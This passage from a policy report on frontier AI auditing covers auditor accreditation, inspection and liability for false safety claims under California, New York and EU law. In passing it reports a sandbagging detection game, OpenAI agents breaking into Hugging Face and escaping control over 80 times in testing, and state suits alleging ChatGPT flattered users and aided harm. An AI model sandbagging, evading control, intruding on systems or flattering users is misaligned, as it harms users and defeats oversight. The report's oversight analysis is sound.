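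Goodfire could carry out a real audit at OpenAI, but preferably not of training runs it has advised on, because it would be judging the results of its own advice. It would need a specific claim to test, control over its report and readers outside the company. A buyout by OpenAI would also have to be ruled out for some time afterward, because a firm that might sell itself to OpenAI has a strong reason to avoid embarrassing it.

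## Accrediting auditors and inspecting their work

OpenAI chose its four embedded assessors itself, and no authority yet exists to check whether an assessor is competent to audit a frontier developer. A hospital reading an audit report therefore has to judge the auditor as well as the model, and it probably lacks the expertise to do both.

Accreditation hands the judgment about the auditor to a specialist body. People often confuse it with other ways of vouching for someone's work.

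| Arrangement | Who vouches | For what | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An authority | An auditing body's competence and independence | The US accreditor ANAB vouches for Schellman, a firm that certifies AI companies |
| Certifying a person | A professional body | One person's knowledge and skills | A proposed credential for biosecurity evaluators |
| Certifying a product | A certification body | One product in a stated version | EU checks on a medical device that uses AI |
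| Certifying a management system | A certification body | A company's procedures | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| Licensing | A government | Fitness to do work that is illegal without the license | A proposed US federal license for AI verifiers |
| Registration | Usually nobody | Only that the auditor has supplied its details | California's registry of AI auditors, due by 2029 |

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB accredits Schellman, and Schellman certified Anthropic's procedures, but neither certified Claude itself. A buyer who sees "certified" on a developer's website could easily think that the certificate covers the model.

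Credentials also do little without inspection. Gujarat's pollution auditors were qualified and regularly recertified, and false reports were still common.

### Setting rules and testing applicants

An accreditor first decides what auditors must be able to do and which conflicts of interest disqualify them. Brundage and colleagues want these requirements to set lasting goals while the methods for meeting them change, as in financial auditing. For example, a rule that AI auditors must use linear probes could be out of date within a year, but a rule that they must be able to bring out a model's hidden abilities, by whatever method works, would last much longer.

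Testing applicants is harder. A practical test would work better than a written exam, which would date quickly, or a list of past audits, which proves little if nobody has checked them. The accreditor could plant flaws in several models, mix those with harmless models, and give each applicant the same access and number of hours. It could prepare new models every few months using the latest techniques, so the test would stay current without changes to the rules.

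An accreditor should count missed flaws and false alarms separately, because a simple count of correct answers can reward an applicant who does no work. In the sandbagging game described earlier, the blue team got one of five models right. Only two of the five were sandbagging, so an applicant who called them all harmless without looking would have scored three. The accreditor should also give some credit to an applicant who says that the available methods can't settle the question, because an auditor who admits this does less harm than one who guesses. Even a good score shows only a minimum of skill, since a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself in training.

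A pass could expire after 12 months unless the auditor passes the newest version of the test. In a small organization, only two or three people may have the skill, so the accreditation could name them and lapse for their specialty if they leave.

### Inspecting audits and removing auditors

The accreditor then has to find out whether auditors work as well on real audits as they did on the test. Suppose an auditor does ten audits in a year, three of them carelessly. An inspector who re-performs two of the ten, chosen at random, has a 47% chance of missing all three careless ones. Re-performing four reduces that chance to 17%.

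Repeating one in five level 1 audits in full would add an estimated $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost. It would be cheaper to read the files of every audit and repeat only the tests that its conclusion depends on most.

The inspector needs the same access the auditor had. The developer has to agree to this in the original contract, and has to keep the model version, filter settings and transcripts. Otherwise it can prevent the inspection by saying, perhaps truthfully, that the tested system no longer exists.

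Two competent teams may also get different results. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously with the scoring rule, so an inspector whose number differed from the auditor's wouldn't have shown that the auditor was incompetent. A better test is whether the auditor had enough evidence for what it wrote.

The accreditor should publish what it inspected and which faults it found, leaving out the developer's secrets. A failure rate based on two or three inspections per auditor each year would be nearly meaningless, so readers need a description of the faults.

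California's new law on AI verifiers, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lists grounds for suspension that almost any accreditor could use. They include false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. An auditor that leaked a model's weights could lose its status for a cybersecurity lapse even if all its conclusions were right. After a suspension, the accreditor should say which of the auditor's earlier reports buyers can still rely on. If the suspended auditor was the only one able to test for biological risk, the accreditor might have to let it keep working under supervision.

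### The accounting oversight board

The usual model for a body that oversees AI auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves the PCAOB's standards and budget.

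According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), the PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies and inspects smaller ones every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the people who did the work, but they don't repeat the whole audit. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the report, which covers audits where the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) explains that such a finding doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts are materially wrong.

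Inspectors also criticize firms' internal quality controls, but the board publishes those criticisms only if the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. The PCAOB (2026) released previously withheld parts of two reports on September 1 for this reason. An AI accreditor could copy this rule, which gives auditors a strong reason to fix problems and spares them public criticism for the ones they fix. The rule would suit faults in training or record-keeping better than faults that cast doubt on a report buyers are already using.

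Inspection results for the Big Four have improved recently. The share of their inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that it was 8% in 2025. The rate was 5% at both Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

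It is unclear whether the Big Four's audits improved as much as the falling rates suggest. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which presents the profession's view, takes the falling rates as a sign of meaningful progress. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results* (2026) puts the odds of such a large drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Something must have changed, but it could have been the audits, the way inspectors worked or the regulator's attitude, and the board hasn't explained which. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the results came from a mostly reconstituted board and inspection program.

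Inspectors were still finding faults, both at BDO and Grant Thornton and in audits of brokerages. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found problems in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025. This is some evidence that inspectors haven't become more lenient overall, though they may have become easier on the largest firms.

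An AI oversight body could avoid this doubt by inspecting some audits every year with an unchanged method, alongside any new methods it adopts. It should also be careful with rankings. Deloitte's 5% comes from three audits out of 64. Even if the 64 were a random sample, which they aren't, Deloitte's true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

The PCAOB's history also shows that an audit regulator is vulnerable to politics. Canadian Accountant reports that the board survived a serious attempt to abolish it, then had its budget cut by 9% and its staff by about 5%. Its chair left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The fee that pays for most of its work fell by 18.4% to $306 million, which is still several times what METR raised in its 2026 funding drive. An equivalent board for AI auditing would start out much smaller and probably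 have fewer political supporters.

### International and European routes

The most developed accreditation system that already covers AI comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, specifies how an organization should manage its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how they correct failures. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the bodies that certify companies to that standard. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what their auditors must know, to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. A national accreditor such as ANAB, or UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks a certifier against both sets of rules and watches its staff carry out audits.

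A buyer can use this system now to help check practice claims, such as whether a developer has an incident procedure and follows it. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how often a model may fail, and a company could follow every procedure and still release a model that helps a novice make a weapon.

The European Union relies on notified bodies to check many products before they go on sale. National authorities designate these organizations, which are usually private, and the manufacturer normally chooses and pays the one that checks its product. These checks can miss fraud when they concentrate on procedures. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, approved its quality system.

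The EU AI Act requires only some high-risk systems to be checked by outside assessors, called notified bodies. Developers of most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list, such as software that ranks job applicants, check their own compliance. Certain biometric systems need a notified body if the developer hasn't fully applied the EU's harmonized standards. The bodies that already check medical devices and similar products also check the AI inside them. The rules for listed high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

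None of this covers frontier models themselves. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the Act gives notified bodies no role in checking them. The European think tank interface has called on the AI Office to set up an accreditation scheme for outside evaluators and on governments to help fund the market. That would fill the gap better than extending the notified-body system, which suits products that don't change after they are checked.

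The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) starts with individual practitioners, planning a consortium to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, with professional certification as a possible later step. Focusing on individuals makes sense while standards for the work are immature, because an experienced person can adapt to a new method faster than a committee can rewrite a standard. But certifying an employee reveals little about whether the employer depends on one client, and a voluntary code doesn't give anyone the right to inspect an audit.

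Weak demand is another problem for voluntary schemes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) says regulation has provided some of the incentive for AI assurance, so deregulation in the United States could weaken the market. The British Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) found that some sustainability labels had achieved little because consumers didn't recognize them. Recognition may come more easily in frontier AI, where developers have only a few large customers and insurers to convince, provided those buyers ask for accredited auditors.

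### Independent verification organizations in the United States

American lawmakers have mostly taken up a different idea, the independent verification organization (IVO). In the original version, a state sets safety goals, licensed private bodies work out technical criteria for meeting them, and developers volunteer to be checked. Companies that pass get a seal of approval and, in some proposals, protection in court.

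California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, keeps the private bodies but drops much of the rest. The California State Assembly's *SB 813* analyzes an earlier version that would have created a state commission and covered audits against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law instead gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency, which must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) by January 1, 2028. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary, and the law states that no developer has to hire an IVO.

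The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, can justify its methods and is free from the developer's control. An IVO may charge the developer market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. The IVO must also report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding. The law doesn't require the agency to repeat audits, so California will examine an IVO's application much more closely than its work unless the agency adds inspections.

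AB 1405, a companion law signed on the same day, requires AI auditors to register but sets few conditions. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered AI audits in California. Auditors pay a fee and supply information, but the digest mentions no test of competence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the attorney general. Lawmakers also weakened a rule that, in an earlier draft, would have barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

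From 2029, California will require every such auditor to join a registry, but they won't have to prove any skill to do so. A separate designation will require skill, but it will be optional. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise that it used a "state-registered auditor" even if that auditor had never tested a language model.

Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from January 1, 2028, the same day as California's deadline for publishing its criteria. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that the auditors must have appropriate expertise, avoid specified conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but it mentions no body that would check this. Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier audits exist. The first auditors under the Illinois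 law may therefore have to vouch for their own compliance with its requirements.

Other states are further behind. A law that Virginia's governor signed in April 2026 only orders a study of IVOs, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Virginia Becomes First State to Legislate Toward Independent AI Safety Verification* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* and a bill in the Minnesota Legislature would each create a license for IVOs. As of August, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed neither among the enacted laws.

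Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft federal bill in June 2026 that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says that an IVO could lose its license for using obsolete methods, which few other schemes mention. An IVO would also be immune from claims over losses caused by a model it had audited. The summary lists no exception for negligence, so a patient harmed by a model that an IVO had carelessly approved could recover nothing from the IVO, though the IVO could lose its license.

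The two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would keep federal licensing but move it to an under secretary who would also oversee the IVOs (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*, 2026). Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser, US policy director at AVERI, which exists to promote third-party AI audits. Purser calls the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praises its auditing provisions but wants some improvements. The bill went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

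### AVERI's two proposals

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program for people and organizations, and a separate body to oversee auditors. The evaluation community could start the accreditation program on its own. The program's basic tier would certify that a person understands AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics. Specialists could add endorsements in fields such as alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. An organization would qualify through its certified staff and its quality-control system.

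People without a certificate could still do limited jobs on an audit, such as technical analysis. Governments might insist on accredited organizations when buying AI for health care or defense. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academics, including graduate students, who have many of the necessary skills and could use the income.

Creating the proposed "auditor of auditors" would require legislation. It would be a nonprofit that could pay more than a government agency and write its own standards, subject to final government approval. It would accredit auditors, examine their work, revoke credentials and issue fines. Its inspections would include having a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. Hybrid bodies of this kind already oversee American securities brokers and electricity networks.

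Without the oversight body, the program would resemble the old system in Gujarat, where auditors were qualified but nobody checked their work. The oversight body is therefore the more important proposal, even though it will take longer to set up. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, until it exists, AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for independent reviews of audit quality. Reviewers could measure, for example, how often two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and publish their results at least quarterly.

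### The case against accrediting now

Many evaluators would say the science is too young for accreditation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. An official list of approved methods could keep weak tests in use for years, and developers would learn to pass them. Testing whether auditors can find newly planted flaws avoids much of this problem because it doesn't prescribe a method. SB 813 also requires the agency to revise its criteria regularly. Still, the accreditor needs staff who can tell when a method has become obsolete, and they are scarce and expensive. If it can't hire them, it would do better to check only auditors' independence and record-keeping, and not try to assess their technical competence.

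Incumbents may also take over the accreditor. Established evaluators know the most about the work, so they will write the first standards, and they may come to define competence as their own way of working. Developers will take part too, since SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both industries significant representation on the accreditor's board, draw money from several sources and let several governments appoint and remove members. The law that created the PCAOB goes further and reserves three of the PCAOB's five board seats for people who aren't certified accountants. Such a limit is easy to enforce, but the outsiders may still defer to the experts.

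Accreditation could shrink a pool of auditors that already has few specialists. A small research group may not have the resources for months of paperwork, while large accounting firms do. California's registry will exempt licensed accountants from some requirements if they meet certain conditions. This is sensible where they already follow similar rules, but it makes entry easiest for firms that may know little about AI. Separate endorsements would help, because a group that only tests for biological risk could qualify for that alone. Researchers also should not need accreditation to publish criticism. Many useful findings come from people with no official status, and a developer could otherwise dismiss those findings as the work of unlicensed amateurs.

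A developer seeking approval prefers a lenient verifier, so competition between verifiers may not improve their methods as intended. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid competing agencies to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't stop a developer from choosing a verifier with a record of approving applicants. A common test for all verifiers would set a minimum standard, and publishing each verifier's approval rate would make leniency easier to notice. Having someone other than the developer assign the verifier would address the problem directly, but SB 813 doesn't require that.

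The most serious objection is to giving audited developers legal protection, because the harm would fall on people who never agreed to it. A 2025 version of SB 813 offered certified developers a defense against some injury claims. If audits are shallow, that defense leaves victims worse off and gives developers less reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues reject granting broad liability shields in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors, which they call "something for nothing". The enacted California law is much better. It makes an audit performed to an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A jury may still give an official-sounding audit more weight than it deserves, so the injured person's lawyers must be able to show what the auditor didn't examine.

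These objections weigh heavily against a compulsory license or a legal shield today, but much less against inspecting auditors' work, which doesn't require a settled science of AI safety. An inspector can already check whether an auditor tested the model it named, kept its transcripts and disclosed what the developer refused to show. Waiting also has a downside, because the Illinois audits will go ahead in 2028 whether or not anyone has checked the auditors.

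### A provisional scheme for 2027 and 2028

An interim scheme could grant auditors provisional recognition for one year at a time, separately for each specialty. A government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute or its US counterpart could prepare the planted-flaw tests, since both have the technical staff and experience with unreleased models. A nonprofit with no developers or auditors on its board could decide which auditors to recognize and publish its reasons, so that a government that wants its own companies to succeed would not control who may criticize them.

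Each year, the inspector would choose at least one finished audit from each recognized auditor and inspect it. The auditor's contracts with developers would have to give the inspector access to the evidence. If a developer refused this clause, its audit would not carry the scheme's name. Donors and insurers could pay for the inspections at first.

Recognition would bring no legal protection and wouldn't be required for any kind of testing, but large buyers could ask for it. The scheme could also expire at the end of 2028 unless its inspectors had published enough results for outsiders to judge whether recognized auditors did better work than unrecognized ones. To allow that comparison, the inspectors would also need to examine some audits by unrecognized auditors, with the consent of those auditors and the developers.

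## Legal liability for false or misleading safety claims

A developer that makes a false safety claim can be liable whether or not anyone has audited the claim. But it is hard to prove that the claim is false, because the developer usually holds most of the evidence.

### What a claimant has to prove

To sue over a false safety claim, a plaintiff needs a statement specific enough to be false. American courts usually treat vague assurances, such as "we take safety seriously", as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague claims, which auditors can't check.

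The claimant then has to show that the statement was false or misleading. Even a true statement can mislead, as when a developer reports only the best of five test runs. The statement usually must also be material, meaning it could affect a reasonable person's decision. The other requirements depend on the type of case.

| Type of case | State of mind | Reliance on the statement | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
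| State suit under California's SB 53 | No proof of intent needed, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Not required | Not required |
| Government suit for consumer deception | Usually not required | Usually not required | Usually not required |
| Customer's suit for fraud | Knowledge or recklessness | Required | Required |
| Investor's suit for securities fraud | Intent or recklessness | Required, though courts often presume it for widely traded shares | A loss that the falsehood caused |
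| Strict product liability | Not required | Usually not required | Injury or damage that a defect caused |

Secrecy most often defeats a case by keeping the plaintiff from showing that the claim was false. Anyone can read the claim and explain why it matters, but the test results that contradict it may exist only on the company's servers, along with the emails that would show what executives knew. A federal judge will dismiss a private suit if the complaint doesn't contain enough facts to make the allegation plausible, and a complaint of fraud needs more detail than most. A customer can therefore lose before gaining the right to demand documents. Investors have an even harder time, because a 1995 law generally bars them from demanding documents until the judge decides their complaint is strong enough to proceed.

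### Getting the documents

A state attorney general can demand documents before suing. California's attorney general did so on September 29, 2026, by subpoenaing OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. The complaint also says that, during the investigation, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Outsiders could hardly have worked out that number from OpenAI's published reports, though it doesn't show how serious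 the episodes were.

If a developer resists a subpoena, the regulator must ask a court to enforce it. Once a lawsuit is under way, both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The developer may still withhold its lawyers' advice, and it can ask the judge to keep trade secrets out of the public record. A regulator may therefore learn that a claim was false and settle the case without the public seeing the evidence.

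### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has extra rules for "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

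The definition of catastrophic risk excludes many safety claims. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for lonely teenagers would almost certainly fall outside this definition.

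Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who never saw a bad test result may honestly deny that one existed, but the denial may still be unreasonable if she should have asked. Even a shallow outside audit might help a developer show that its claim was reasonable.

Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, depending on severity, and only the attorney general may sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so one that lied about catastrophic risk would violate the law without facing this penalty. The state might still be able to sue that developer under California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices.

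SB 53 requires developers to publish information but not to hire an auditor. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties and disclose, with each new model, how much outside evaluators were involved. It could apparently comply by truthfully stating that none were involved. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. Lawmakers also added the good-faith exception late in the process and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a later Assembly analysis.

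California's SB 53 does help later investigators. For example, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's design as trusting companies to choose and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The penalties are small for companies of this size, so the law's effect depends largely on whether the state uses that power. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

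### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own framework

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to follow it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of not following its framework.

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against deception, sabotage and similar behavior in such models, and the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it believed this model lacked.

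Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. The company also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. A prosecutor would therefore have had to prove that OpenAI misread its own document and that this reading was unreasonable. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

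The September complaint is simpler. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document to meet the legal requirement. OpenAI said there that it would assess each new model for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

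OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control. Anyone can see that the tiers are missing, so secrecy is less of an obstacle here, but it is unclear whether OpenAI assigned tiers without publishing them. If it did, its published summaries may have been incomplete, since SB 53 requires them to include the results of assessments made under the framework. If it assigned no tiers, it may have broken the framework.

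Even a successful case might cost OpenAI little. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing category counts separately. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation.

Neither complaint had led to a publicly announced SB 53 penalty by early December 2026. California's November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but its title page cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta probably chose those laws partly because he wants a judge to change how OpenAI works, and under SB 53 he can seek only a civil penalty against the developer. The Hugging Face attack may also have fallen short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophe.

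### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026. The amendment brought the act close to SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

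New York's RAISE Act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state attorney general can sue large developers under the act, but members of the public can't (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

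New York goes further than California by setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers and, according to Davis Polk, enforce some of the rules against them. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies before anything goes wrong. But New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires publication and incident reports rather than a third-party audit. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's will require audits, starting in 2028.

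### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

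Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, or refuses the Commission access to a model. Covering incomplete information is useful because a developer can mislead a regulator by leaving out a bad result. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so it depends less on the developer's records.

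This power doesn't directly cover a misleading claim on a company's website. The Commission would have to show that the developer broke one of its duties or repeated the claim in reply to a formal request. National consumer law may cover the public statement.

The act lets a developer do its own testing. Under the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, developers also have qualified independent evaluators test each model, and they give the AI Office a report on its risks. A developer can skip the independent testing if it can show that the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if it looks early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

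Both exceptions are reasonable but open to abuse. A developer could call each new model similar to the last one, or set conditions that no capable evaluator would accept. The evaluation is also narrower than an audit, because it doesn't have to cover the company's claims about its practices. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the early signatories. Meta declined to sign, and must show that it complies with the act by other means.

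| Law | Outside check | What the developer must disclose | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not required | A framework, a report with each new model, and serious incidents | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | Not required | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Not required by the act; the code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions | Technical documents for the AI Office, and serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

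### Attempts to override state law

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested it might use its authority to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

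An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, or a court could find that it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. SB 53 was still in force in late 2026, but its text says it does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A developer with a large military contract may therefore have an argument against complying that other developers lack.

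Developers may also bring constitutional challenges. xAI sued over a separate California law that requires summaries of training data, arguing that it forces the company to speak and give up trade secrets. Sokhansanj notes that developers could use these arguments against other transparency laws. The arguments would probably work better against a duty to publish a framework than against a ban on false statements, because the Constitution gives little protection to false advertising. But a system card isn't an ordinary advertisement, so a developer could argue that it deserves more protection.

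At the federal level, companies have begun adopting a safety framework from President Trump that Duball describes as self-regulatory in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Duball also cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. Neither the FTC nor the states need a special AI law to investigate. The states' general consumer laws would also be harder for Congress to override than SB 53, because they apply to every kind of business.

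### Consumer deception

Under federal law, a company deceives consumers if it makes a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. Companies also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. This rule is particularly useful when evidence is secret, because the FTC can win by showing that the company had no adequate evidence, even if nobody knows whether the claim was true.

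In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. Independent testing put the accuracy at 53% on general-purpose text. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. The case was easy because outsiders could test the product, which they can't do with a developer's claim that its internal monitoring has found no sandbagging.

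A Texas case from 2024 involved a claim closer to those in a system card. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a fine. The settlement requires the company to explain how it calculates such figures when it advertises them, or have an independent auditor check them. A court order or settlement can therefore lead to an audit that no statute requires.

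### The suits by eight attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. According to the suits, the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged some people to harm themselves or others. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states also allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings.

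*8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose risks it knew about. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. This would go far beyond correcting a misleading statement.

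OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It said that no system can be perfect, that it would keep adding safeguards, and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry rather than one company. These protections may help OpenAI show that it took care, but they don't settle whether its earlier statements were true. As of early December, the cases were pending and nobody had proved the allegations in court.

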